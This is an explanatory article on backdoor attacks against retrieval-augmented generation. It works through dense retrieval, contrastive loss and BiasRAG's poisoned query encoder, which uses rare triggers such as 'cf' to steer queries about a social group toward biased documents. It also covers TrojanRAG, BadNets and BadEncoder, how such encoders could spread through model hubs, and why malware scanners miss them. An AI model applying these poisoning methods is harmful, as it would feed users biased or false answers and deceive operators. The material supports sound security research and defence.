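# Backdoor attacks on retrieval-augmented generation through poisoned query encoders and knowledge bases

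## How dense retrieval works and what a backdoor is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a component called the retriever fetches documents for a query from a knowledge base, and a language model receives them before it answers. The knowledge base, also called the corpus, may be an encyclopaedia, a company's manuals or a set of web pages. Operators can change the information available to the model by editing the knowledge base, without retraining the model, and they can inspect the documents retrieved for an answer.

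This design also allows attacks that don't modify the language model. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, separates three components. The corpus determines what information is available, the retriever determines what the system selects, and the generator (the language model) determines how the answer uses it. An attacker can compromise the first two together by supplying the network that turns queries into vectors and adding documents to the knowledge base. The system then behaves normally on most queries but retrieves the attacker's documents for a chosen few. *Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi et al., 2025) presents an attack of this kind, BiasRAG, which makes a system produce biased answers about a chosen social group.

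### From query to answer

Before a RAG system receives any queries, its operator splits the documents into passages, and a network called the document encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers or more. An index stores these vectors. When a query arrives, a query encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The retriever scores that vector against the stored ones and returns the k passages with the highest scores, which is called top-k retrieval. The system adds those passages to the prompt with the query, and the language model writes an answer.

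*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) named the technique. The paper's system used a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words as its knowledge base, and BART, a 400-million-parameter model that is small by today's standards, as its generator. BART read each retrieved passage separately, and the system combined the results, weighting each by the probability the retriever assigned to its passage. In what Tran and colleagues describe as today's standard form, the generator takes the query, all k documents and an instruction together.

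On Natural Questions, a test set of real Google searches, the 2020 system from Lewis and colleagues gave exactly the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for an 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval. When no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, the system still got 11.8% of questions right from what the generator had learned in training. Retrieved text therefore strongly influences the answer but does not fully determine it, so an attacker who controls what the retriever returns does not automatically control what the model writes.

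### The score and the training loss

The two-encoder design comes from Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. Their score for a query $q$ and a document $d$ is

$$s(q,d) = E_q(q)\cdot E_d(d),$$

where $E_q$ is the query encoder, $E_d$ is the document encoder and the dot is the dot product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. Each encoder was a separate copy of BERT, an early language model, with an output of 768 numbers. More elaborate scoring functions exist, some of which read the query and the document together. The dot product has the practical merit that the document's half of the calculation does not depend on the query, so the operator can do it once in advance.

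This kind of retrieval is called dense, unlike keyword methods such as BM25, which rank documents by the words they share with the query. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. A keyword search would probably miss a passage that answers it using the word "villain", but a dense retriever can match the two. On Natural Questions, their retriever placed a passage containing the answer among the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, a dataset whose annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words.

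Encoders learn to place related texts near each other from examples. Each training example has a query $q$, one relevant document $d^+$ (the positive) and $n$ irrelevant documents $d^-_1,\dots,d^-_n$ (the negatives). The ordinary contrastive loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s(q,d^-_j)}},$$

where $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the total weight that falls on the relevant document. The loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1, so training raises the score of the right document relative to the others.

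The choice of negatives matters a good deal. Karpukhin and colleagues obtained most of theirs without extra work by reusing the correct passages for other queries in the same training batch. They got their best results after adding a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer. Just 1,000 query–passage pairs were enough for the dense retriever to overtake BM25 on the development questions. The loss does not check whether the document labelled as the positive really answers the query. The encoder learns whatever association the examples contain, and a poisoned loss exploits this.

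### Why the document encoder stays fixed

Operators usually stop training the document encoder once they have built the index, because it produced every stored vector and updating it would mean embedding the whole knowledge base again. For this reason, Lewis and colleagues kept the document encoder and index fixed. They fine-tuned only the query encoder and the generator, and found that this was enough for strong performance.

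Karpukhin and colleagues needed about 8.8 hours on eight GPUs to embed 21 million Wikipedia passages, and another 8.5 hours on one server to build the index. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) calls re-embedding prohibitive in practice, and estimates that a corpus of a billion documents would take several days on high-end hardware. That judgement seems too strong for smaller collections. The same paper quotes commercial prices of 2 and 13 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so embedding the 21 million passages would cost roughly 55 to 360 dollars, assuming about 1.3 tokens per word. Disruption to a running service is probably the larger obstacle for many operators.

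An operator also cannot replace the document encoder and keep the old vectors, because separately trained encoders arrange their vector spaces differently and a dot product between vectors from two of them means little. *DEPT* (2026) points out that further training of a single model can cause the same mismatch. The tuned model may retrieve better once all the documents are re-embedded, but still work badly with the index built before tuning.

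Changing the query encoder doesn't require re-embedding the stored documents, because each query's vector is used for only one search. An operator can train the query encoder against the stored vectors and start using it the same day. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) treats this as the normal way to fine-tune the embedding model of a RAG system, and *Learning from What You Retrieve* (2026) describes industrial systems in which the query encoder is the only part that engineers can adapt. Operators can also avoid re-embedding when they upgrade to a new model. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) trained a small layer that maps the new model's query vectors into the old model's space, and recovered 95–99% of the retrieval quality of a full re-embedding.

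*Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025), by contrast, trains both the query encoder and the passage encoder, pausing at intervals to recompute the index. Many current embedding models encode queries and documents with one network and distinguish them by a short prefix, such as "query:" or "passage:" for the E5 models that *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) tested. Such a system can still end up with two different encoders. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) initializes a separate query encoder from the same pretrained weights and trains it while keeping the document vectors fixed.

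For an attacker, a fixed document encoder is a stationary target. Bagwe and colleagues freeze it in BiasRAG and alter only the query encoder.

### A worked example

A fictional pump maker's support system searches three documents. Each embedding has two numbers instead of 768 to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. A customer asks how to start the pump, and the query encoder turns the question into the vector (2, 0.2).

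| Document | Stored vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 | 2.0 |
| Safety complaint | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 |
| Unrelated page | (−1, 0) | 2 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 | −2.0 |

The manual ranks first, so the language model receives only the manual when k = 1 and also receives the complaint when k = 2. Since the document vectors are fixed, the ranking depends only on the query vector. The complaint would rank above the manual for any query vector whose second number is larger than its first.

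The same numbers show what fine-tuning does to the query encoder. If the manual is the positive and the other two documents are the negatives, the manual's share of the weight is $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{0.2}+e^{-2})$, or about 0.84, and the loss is about 0.17. The complaint has a share of 0.14 and the unrelated page 0.02. With the documents fixed, the direction in which the query vector must move to reduce the loss fastest is

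$$(1-p^+)\,E_d(d^+) - \sum_{j} p_j\,E_d(d^-_j),$$

where $p^+$ is the positive's share and $p_j$ is the share of the $j$-th negative. Here that comes to about (0.17, −0.14), which points towards the manual and away from the complaint. The unrelated page hardly matters because its score is already so low. An attacker who trains the encoder can use the same pull with a different document as the positive.

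### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears when an input meets a condition chosen by the attacker and stays absent otherwise. The feature of the input that activates it is the trigger. Training has two aims: the attacker's output on inputs with the trigger, and normal output on the rest. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRAG*, write these aims as a loss with two sums, which in slightly simplified notation is

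$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{q\in Q_p} \ell\big(F(q\oplus\tau),\,y_t\big) + \sum_{(q,y)\in Q_c} \ell\big(F(q),\,y\big).$$

Here $F$ is the model, $\tau$ is the trigger, and $q\oplus\tau$ is a query with the trigger added. $y_t$ is the attacker's target output, and $y$ is the correct output for a clean query. $Q_p$ is the set of queries the attacker poisons, $Q_c$ is the set of clean examples, and $\ell$ is an ordinary training loss. The second sum keeps the attack hidden, since without it the model might fail on ordinary inputs and the owner would notice.

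Tran and colleagues also use this dependence on a trigger to distinguish a backdoor from plain corpus poisoning, in which the attacker only adds documents to the knowledge base to mislead the system on particular questions.

Backdoor attacks predate RAG. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attack on a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier. The attacker copies some training images, adds a small mark (the trigger) to each copy, gives the copies labels of the attacker's choice, and trains the network as usual on the originals and copies. The customer accepts the network if it is accurate enough on a private set of test images, but those images do not contain the trigger, so the test cannot reveal the backdoor. On handwritten digits, the backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the attack,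 and gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of marked images.

Gu and colleagues then tested the attack on American road signs. Their networks classified stop signs with a Post-it-sized sticker as speed-limit signs in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the sticker. Average accuracy on clean signs ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. But for the network trained with one sticker design, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The backdoor was weaker but still worked after a user retrained the network on Swedish signs. Accuracy on those signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it.

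Backdoor attacks on language models followed. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, assumed a victim who downloads a checkpoint (a file of trained weights) and fine-tunes it before use. The attacker therefore has to minimise the attack loss that will remain after fine-tuning, which the victim controls. Their triggers were rare strings such as "cf", because a common word would set off the backdoor on ordinary text and fine-tuning would probably overwrite the backdoor.

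In their test on film reviews, a clean BERT classifier had an accuracy of 92.9%. When the attacker knew the victim's training data, the poisoned version had an accuracy of 93.1% and classified every negative review with the trigger as positive. When the attacker had only reviews from another site, IMDb, the method still flipped 99.8% of the negative reviews, while a simpler attack in the style of BadNets flipped 14.5%. With Yelp or Amazon reviews instead of IMDb, the simpler attack also reached 100%.

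These early targets were classifiers that output a single label. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example in a model that writes text. The model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. After poisoning, it agrees with the wrong suggestion whenever the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", and otherwise answers as before.

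### Measuring success and stealth

Two metrics measure how well an attack meets its two training aims. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked queries that give the attacker's result. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) defines it as the probability, over test inputs $x$, that $F'(\tau(x)) = y^{\mathrm{atk}}(x)$, where $F'$ is the backdoored model, $\tau(x)$ is the input with the trigger inserted and $y^{\mathrm{atk}}(x)$ is the output the attacker wants. Clean performance is how well the compromised system does on queries without the trigger, usually compared with an uncompromised system on the same queries.

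An attack success rate (ASR) is only meaningful when compared with a clean model's error rate on the same inputs. Kurita and colleagues' clean classifier mislabelled 4.2% of the negative reviews containing the trigger words, so only the part of the ASR above 4.2% is due to the backdoor.

In RAG, an attack's success can be measured at retrieval or in the final answer. For the pump maker, one study might count a success when the safety complaint reaches the top k results, and another only when the written answer repeats it. The first success rate can be much higher than the second, because the language model may also be given the manual, or may answer from its own training. Clean performance can likewise be measured by the quality of retrieval or the quality of the answers.

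## How an attacker could supply the encoder and the documents

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and can change. Published attacks on retrieval assume the attacker controls the encoder, some of the documents, or both. Some of these assumptions would be much harder to meet in practice than others.

### Control of the encoder only

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studies an attacker who supplies only a retriever checkpoint. The victim downloads it, uses it to index their own documents and runs the search locally. The attacker may change the retriever's weights in any way before publishing them, but cannot add, edit or delete documents. The attacker also does not alter the language model, which in this study is a search agent that writes its own follow-up queries and decides when to stop searching. The attacker can practise on a similar agent or on records of past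 searches, but cannot inspect the victim's.

The attacker needs to know the corpus, because the training examples for the backdoor come from it. Anyone can get a copy of public papers or official manuals, but the attacker would have to guess the contents of a company's private files.

In the pump maker's system, this attacker could make a triggered question retrieve the safety complaint or the unrelated page, which are already in the index, but not a false instruction that nobody has written.

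### Control of some documents only

Other attackers leave the model weights unchanged and write documents that the retriever will rank highly. Tran and colleagues sort these attacks by what the attacker knows. A black-box attacker can only observe the system's behavior, such as which kinds of passage it seems to select, and writes plausible text of that kind. A grey-box attacker can also obtain embeddings through a commercial interface. A white-box attacker has the retriever's weights and can calculate how a change of wording would move a document's vector. If the victim uses a public checkpoint, an attacker can get white-box access by downloading the same file.

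Most documents-only attacks have no trigger, but some do, such as Phantom and AgentPoison. In both, the attacker optimises the documents so that the retriever returns them only when the query contains a chosen trigger. Both assume that the attacker can read the weights of the retriever and the language model, though neither attack changes those weights.

### Control of both

In TrojanRAG and BiasRAG, the attacker controls both the encoder and the documents. In TrojanRAG, Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the retriever, adds texts to the knowledge base and publishes the result on a third-party platform, where users download it to add to the information available to their language model. The attacker does not need to know that model's architecture or weights.

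In BiasRAG the encoder and the documents reach the victim separately. The attacker has to know which document encoder the victim will use, because the altered query encoder works only with the vector space it was trained against. The attacker needs only a general idea of the queries, since Bagwe and colleagues write documents relevant to the target group as a whole and not to particular questions. But their formula for choosing the documents scores the language model's output, so an attacker without access to the victim's model would presumably need a substitute to test on.

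None of these attacks alters the language model, but some other attacks on RAG do. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies a language model containing a backdoor that extracts private information. Tran and colleagues also describe BALD, in which the attacker fine-tunes the language model so that a trigger in a retrieved document causes unsafe behaviour.

### The two-stage scenario

Bagwe and colleagues describe how the BiasRAG attacker would reach a victim. The attacker publishes a query encoder that looks useful, perhaps one specialised for a field, on a public model hub. Developers download it, and some fine-tune it lightly on their own data. The attacker monitors download statistics and user comments. Once adoption seems likely, the attacker places documents where victims' systems will collect them through web crawlers, data vendors or internal uploads. The victims' software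 then indexes these documents along with everything else.

The attacker doesn't have to break into a server, because the victim installs the encoder and the victim's own ingestion process brings in the documents. The two events could be months apart, and neither would look like an intrusion in the victim's logs.

But the attacker has little control once the encoder is public. A victim has to adopt it, pair it with the right document encoder, and not remove the backdoor by fine-tuning. Download statistics usually don't identify who downloaded a file, so the attacker may not know whose knowledge base to target. The poisoned documents must also get into the same victim's index, but a crawler may never visit the page that hosts them, or the operator may filter them out.

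The trigger also has to reach the encoder in a query. Bagwe and colleagues assume that at least one free-text channel reaches the encoder, and argue that even systems with fixed query templates usually pass on some raw user text. Their main triggers are rare strings such as "cf", which the attacker can type or a user can paste in with copied text. For systems that strip out meaningless fragments, they propose using an ordinary phrase as the trigger, though more users would set it off by accident.

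The harm the attack can do depends partly on who enters the trigger. If an attacker types "cf" into a chatbot, only the attacker sees the biased answer, unless they publish it or it feeds into something else. In one scenario described by Cheng and colleagues, the attacker uses a secret trigger to produce false content and then spreads it. In another, the trigger is a common request such as "Can you tell me?", which ordinary users activate without knowing.

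### Would anyone adopt the encoder?

Developers reuse embedding models on a large scale. Hugging Face, the main public hub for model weights, hosts more than two million models, and the most downloaded is a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that it had 255.4 million downloads in a snapshot of 9 July 2026, or 9.1% of all downloads among the 3,000 most popular models. One server can download the same file many times, so the number of users is probably far smaller.

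The same concentration means that a new, unknown encoder would probably attract few users. Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of its models had fewer than 200 total downloads, while the top 200 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. By August, no model released in 2026 had entered the top 25, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's mid-year figures. A small number of users may be enough for an attacker who wants victims in one narrow field, but these figures are evidence against a single poisoned encoder spreading through the industry.

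Security warnings don't seem to stop developers from using a model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. The study found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in the code of at least one open-source project, and traced the flagged models to 419 fine-tuned derivatives and more than 1,200 deployed applications. It also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used the models, and found no sign that developers checked where a model came from. Many of the flags concern file formats that could run hidden code, so a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. The study is good evidence that developers rarely check, but weaker evidence about embedding models, because it covers models of all kinds.

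### Documented attacks on model hubs

Criminals have repeatedly used model hubs to spread malware. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). Its creators had copied the real release's description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reported that the repository had recorded more than 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but that HiddenLayer considered the figures almost certainly inflated. The download count is therefore not a reliable measure of the number of victims. An attacker may be able to persuade people to use a poisoned encoder in the same way, by borrowing a known name and faking popularity.

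Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the Hugging Face models they scanned. One of the 41 gave an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. It had gone undetected for three days and had 108 downloads when the scan found it.

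These incidents show that attackers can publish harmful files on a hub and that people download them, but none involved a backdoored retriever. In each case the harm came from code that ran on the victim's computer, whereas a poisoned query encoder runs no unusual code and only computes misleading vectors. This also limits what the scans can find. Ali and Case's tool monitors for harmful operating-system actions, such as opening a connection to an outside server, and a backdoored encoder would perform none. Safer file formats have the same limit. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, notes that the SafeTensors format protects against code hidden in a model file but not against malicious behaviour of the model itself.

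There appears to be no public report of a backdoored retriever in real use. BiasRAG, TrojanRAG and the attacks of Xu and colleagues are all laboratory demonstrations, in which the researchers played both attacker and victim. The usual scanners would miss a backdoored retriever, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none exists, but it also gives no reason to think the attack is common.

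### Would the documents get in?

Bagwe and colleagues name Wikipedia, Reddit and commercial retrieval services as ways to get passages into a victim's knowledge base. They cite earlier work for these routes but do not test them. On Wikipedia, for example, a planted passage would have to go unremoved by editors long enough for a crawler to copy it, which is a separate requirement from the retriever returning it afterwards.

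Xu and colleagues doubt that attackers can usually write to the corpus. They give the example of a victim who indexes scientific papers or official technical documentation. The attacker can read everything in such a collection but can't change it. This is a serious objection to BiasRAG and TrojanRAG, which both rely on planted text. The objection is weaker for a system that indexes the open web or lets customers submit files.

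A curated corpus doesn't protect against every backdoored retriever. Xu and colleagues' attacks need no planted document, because the encoder can push useful evidence out of the results, keep returning a document that is already there, or prolong an agent's search. But the attacker has less control, since they can only use existing text. A fairness attack would need suitably biased passages in the victim's collection, which may be easy to find in an archive of forum posts and hard to find in a set of product manuals.

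An attacker who wants to supply both the encoder and the documents needs a victim who has adopted the encoder and whose knowledge base accepts outside text. Fewer systems will meet both conditions than either one, so the joint attack is probably the least likely of the three to reach a randomly chosen operator, even if it gives the attacker the most control when it does.

### How official taxonomies class these risks

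The attack falls under several categories in the 2026 Top 10 risks for applications built on language models, published by the security non-profit OWASP. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses among the ten. The security vendor Invicti reports that supply chain, which includes misplaced trust in downloaded files, is fourth and data and model poisoning is fifth, each one place lower than in the previous edition. Indusface's *OWASP LLM08* describes the vector and embedding category in the 2025 edition as covering attacks on embedding pipelines, vector databases and similarity search. A downloaded query encoder with a backdoor fits all three categories, and a planted document fits the poisoning and embedding categories.

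MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The ATLAS entry *RAG Poisoning* covers the document half of the attack, in which an adversary puts malicious content where a RAG system will index it, possibly so that the system always retrieves it for a specific query. The definition does not include changes to the retriever, so it does not cover a poisoned encoder.

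ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels with version 5.0.0: "feasible" for techniques that work in research settings, "demonstrated" for those that work in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" for those used by an attacker in a real incident. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, lists RAG Poisoning as "demonstrated". Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports that version 5.4.0, from February 2026, added techniques related to AI agents.

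NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that Vectra AI summarises as evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. Both the altered encoder and the planted documents would count as poisoning under that scheme. These four categories come from the January 2024 edition, and the March 2025 edition lists poisoned data and models for generative AI under supply-chain attacks.

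## Training a query encoder to carry a hidden association

An attacker can put a backdoor into a query encoder with the same contrastive training used for a clean one, by changing some of the query-document pairs in the training data. In the first phase of BiasRAG, Bagwe and colleagues pair queries about a chosen social group with biased language if they contain a trigger, and leave the other queries paired with their correct documents. Tran and colleagues classify the attack as a training-time backdoor in the retriever.

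The attacker needs a copy of the document encoder that the victim will use, a set of queries with their relevant documents, one or more triggers, and a list of words that express the bias (the target concept). The document encoder turns each word into a vector, and these vectors don't change during training because the encoder stays fixed. Documents that use similar language should have vectors nearby. Training moves the vectors of queries that contain a trigger towards that region.

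*Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) argues that retriever backdoors mostly depend on poisoning training data, which is often impractical without access to the original data or control of the victim's fine-tuning. This objection is fair for attackers who must tamper with someone else's training run, but it applies less to the BiasRAG attacker, who trains the encoder before publishing it and so controls all the data.

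### The target loss

Let $q$ be a query about the target group and $q\oplus\tau$ the same query with the trigger $\tau$ appended. Its relevant document is $d^+$, and $D^-$ is a set of irrelevant documents. The symbol $d^b$ stands for one entry on the list of biased words (the $b$ is a label, not a power). As before, $s$ is the dot product of the two embeddings. The target loss for one example is

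$$\ell_T = -\log \frac{e^{s(q\oplus\tau,\,d^b)}}{e^{s(q\oplus\tau,\,d^b)}+e^{s(q\oplus\tau,\,d^+)}+\sum_{d^-\in D^-} e^{s(q\oplus\tau,\,d^-)}}.$$

The backdoor loss is the ordinary contrastive loss with different labels. For a triggered query, the biased word is the positive, and the document that answers the query is added to the negatives. Lowering the loss pulls the query towards the biased word and pushes it away from the correct document. Pushing it away matters because that document competes with the attacker's material for a place in the top k results.

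Training lowers this loss by adjusting only the query encoder's weights. Bagwe and colleagues sum the loss over every word on the list. Each word pulls the query vector towards that word's vector, so together they pull it roughly towards the average of the list. The target is therefore an area of meaning, so the attacker does not have to choose a particular document yet.

The pump maker's support system can illustrate the effect with small numbers and without a social group. Questions about the pump replace queries about the target group, and the attacker wants questions with the trigger to evoke the idea that the pump is unsafe. The safety complaint's vector, (0, 1), represents this target concept. An encoder without the backdoor gives little weight to a meaningless string, so the customer's question with the trigger starts at (1.9, 0.3), close to the question without it at (2, 0.2). Suppose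 training moves the question with the trigger to (0.4, 2.2).

| Document | Score before | $e^{\text{score}}$ before | Score after | $e^{\text{score}}$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (1, 0) | 1.9 | 6.69 | 0.4 | 1.49 |
| Safety complaint (0, 1) | 0.3 | 1.35 | 2.2 | 9.03 |
| Unrelated page (−1, 0) | −1.9 | 0.15 | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| Total | | 8.19 | | 11.19 |

Before training, the complaint's share of the total weight (its softmax probability) is 1.35 / 8.19 = 0.165, and the target loss is −log 0.165 = 1.80. After training, the share is 9.03 / 11.19 = 0.807 and the loss is −log 0.807 = 0.21. The complaint now scores 2.2 and the manual 0.4, so the complaint ranks first.

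The starting position also determines which way the query moves. With the complaint as the positive, the direction that lowers the loss fastest is now

$$0.835\,(0,1) - 0.817\,(1,0) - 0.018\,(-1,0) \approx (-0.80,\ 0.84).$$

The query moves away from the manual about as strongly as it moves towards the complaint. At (0.4, 2.2), the same calculation gives only (−0.07, 0.19) because the complaint already has most of the weight.

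### Keeping the backdoor narrow

Every example in the target loss contains both the trigger and the target group. An encoder could fit all of them with a broader rule, such as moving every query that contains the trigger, or every query about the group. BiasRAG has two more losses, whose examples contradict these rules.

The non-target loss covers queries about other groups that contain the trigger. For such a query $q'$, with its own relevant document $d^+$ and irrelevant documents $D^-$, it is

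$$\ell_N = -\log \frac{e^{s(q'\oplus\tau,\,d^+)}}{e^{s(q'\oplus\tau,\,d^+)}+\sum_{d^-\in D^-} e^{s(q'\oplus\tau,\,d^-)}}.$$

The loss is small when the query still retrieves its correct document despite the trigger. The printed formula instead has $q'$ in the numerator but $q$ in the denominator. This looks like a mistake, since the fraction would then mix two queries and could exceed 1. The version above follows the accompanying text, in which the non-target query should align with its relevant document.

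Bagwe and colleagues leave the biased words out of this loss, because including them as negatives might weaken the link between the trigger and the concept. As a result, the loss keeps the correct document above the irrelevant ones but doesn't directly keep the concept below it. Suppose the unrelated page describes the company's hoses, and a customer asks about hoses in a question that contains the trigger. With the query at (−2, 0.2), the hose page scores 2 and the pump manual −2, and the loss is about 0.02. If the trigger moved the query to (−2, 3), neither score would change and the loss would still be about 0.02, but the complaint would score 3 and rank first. A real training set has many irrelevant documents pointing in many directions, and such a move would probably increase the scores of some of them and raise the loss. Bagwe and colleagues report little added bias for other groups,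 so this gap may matter less in practice than it does with three documents.

The clean loss covers queries about the target group without the trigger:

$$\ell_C = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,\,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,\,d^+)}+\sum_{d^-\in D^-} e^{s(q,\,d^-)}+e^{s(q,\,d^b)}}.$$

For a clean query, the relevant document is again the positive and the biased word is one of the negatives, so training pulls the query towards its document and away from the biased word. For the clean pump question at (2, 0.2), the clean loss is 0.17, the same as in training without the backdoor, and the manual still ranks first. If this question had moved to (0.4, 2.2) along with the triggered one, the manual's share would be 1.49 / 11.19 = 0.13 and the clean loss would be 2.01.

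The printed formula for the total clean loss adds up over queries about the other groups, although the text describes it as protecting the target group. Taken literally, it would leave the encoder free to move every query about the target group, with or without the trigger, so this is probably another misprint. Following the text, the losses divide the queries like this:

| | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
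|---|---|---|
| Query about the target group | Target loss: move towards the concept | Clean loss: keep the document, move away from the concept |
| Query about another group | Non-target loss: keep the document | No loss of its own |

Most user queries fall in the empty cell. Bagwe and colleagues mixed a small share of poisoned examples into the retriever's training data, so the ordinary examples presumably keep the embeddings of these queries from shifting.

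The losses in the first phase train the encoder to align the target group with a social bias when the trigger is present and to keep the two apart otherwise. The paper describes this phase more broadly, as aligning the group with the bias.

### The combined objective

Write $\mathcal{L}_T$, $\mathcal{L}_N$ and $\mathcal{L}_C$ for the three losses added up over all their examples, and $\eta_q$ for the weights of the query encoder. The attacker looks for the weights that solve

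$$\min_{\eta_q}\ \mathcal{L}_T+\lambda_N\mathcal{L}_N+\lambda_C\mathcal{L}_C.$$

The numbers $\lambda_N$ and $\lambda_C$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much the attacker cares about normal behaviour.

With both weights set to 1 and one query for each loss, the total loss in the pump example starts at 1.80 + 0.02 + 0.17 = 1.99. Moving only the triggered pump question cuts it to 0.40, while moving the clean pump question as well would raise it to about 2.2, so minimising the total favours an encoder that separates the two. A smaller $\lambda_C$ reduces the penalty for moving the clean question. At 0.1, moving both questions would lower the total from 1.84 to 0.43. Separating them would still be slightly better, at 0.25, but training might move both if the encoder could not easily distinguish them.

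Dropping a term altogether would change the attack in these ways:

- Without the target loss there is no backdoor. The remaining examples only teach the encoder to ignore the trigger and retrieve the correct document.
- Without the non-target loss, the trigger would probably move queries on any subject. A question about hoses could return the complaint about the pump, and a user who pasted in the trigger by accident would get an obviously odd result.
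- Without the clean loss, the encoder could associate the whole group with the concept. Ordinary customers asking about the pump would then get the complaint, and so would the operator's own tests.

These predictions follow from the examples each loss contains. Bagwe and colleagues' main ablation removes one phase of the attack at a time, so it does not measure what each loss contributes. The closest measurement comes from an older attack on images.

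### Earlier backdoors in pre-trained encoders

The early backdoors developed by Gu and colleagues and by Kurita and colleagues tied a trigger to a final label, so the attacker had to know roughly what the victim would use the model for. Two 2021 papers removed this requirement by tying the trigger to a representation, the vector that an encoder passes to whatever the victim builds on top of it.

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) attacks image encoders. The attacker picks a reference image from the class they want, such as a photograph of a truck, and trains the encoder to give any image with a small white square nearly the same vector as the reference. A victim later trains a classifier on the encoder's vectors. The attacker doesn't tamper with the classifier or its training data, but if the classifier recognises the reference as a truck, it will probably classify every image with the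 square as a truck too.

Their objective also has three terms. Let $f$ be the clean encoder and $f'$ the altered one, $x$ an ordinary image, $r$ the reference image and $e$ the trigger. For one image and one reference, the loss is

$$L=-\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x\oplus e),f'(r)\big)-\lambda_1\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(r),f(r)\big)-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x),f(x)\big),$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1. The terms bring triggered images close to the reference, hold the reference where the clean encoder put it, and hold ordinary images where they were.

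Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn and measured the effect on a classifier of everyday objects. A classifier built on the clean encoder was 76.14% accurate and labelled 10.38% of images with the square as trucks.

| Term removed | Accuracy on clean images | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Triggered images move to the reference | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Reference stays in place | 75.85% | 59.15% |
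| Ordinary images stay in place | 50.08% | 9.09% |

The last row is the most informative for BiasRAG. Removing the term that protects ordinary images ruined the attack as well as the accuracy, because the classifier became so unreliable that it no longer recognised the reference image. A term for clean behaviour can therefore help the attack work as well as hide it. However, BadEncoder works on images and has no counterpart to BiasRAG's non-target loss, so the experiment does not estimate what that loss contributes.

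Jia and colleagues also attacked CLIP, an OpenAI model with separate encoders for images and text. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing an image's vector with the vectors of short class descriptions and picking the closest. This is much like dense retrieval, with the image as the query and the descriptions as the documents. The attack altered only the image encoder, so the descriptions' vectors stayed the same, as the documents' vectors do in BiasRAG.

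In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to language models such as BERT. They chose a vector in advance, for instance one with a 1 in every position, and trained the model to output it for any text with the trigger. For text without the trigger, they trained the model to match a frozen copy of the clean model, using the squared difference between the two outputs as the loss. Shen and colleagues explain that without this step, the output for ordinary text would also become the attacker's vector. BiasRAG's clean loss guards against the same kind of failure.

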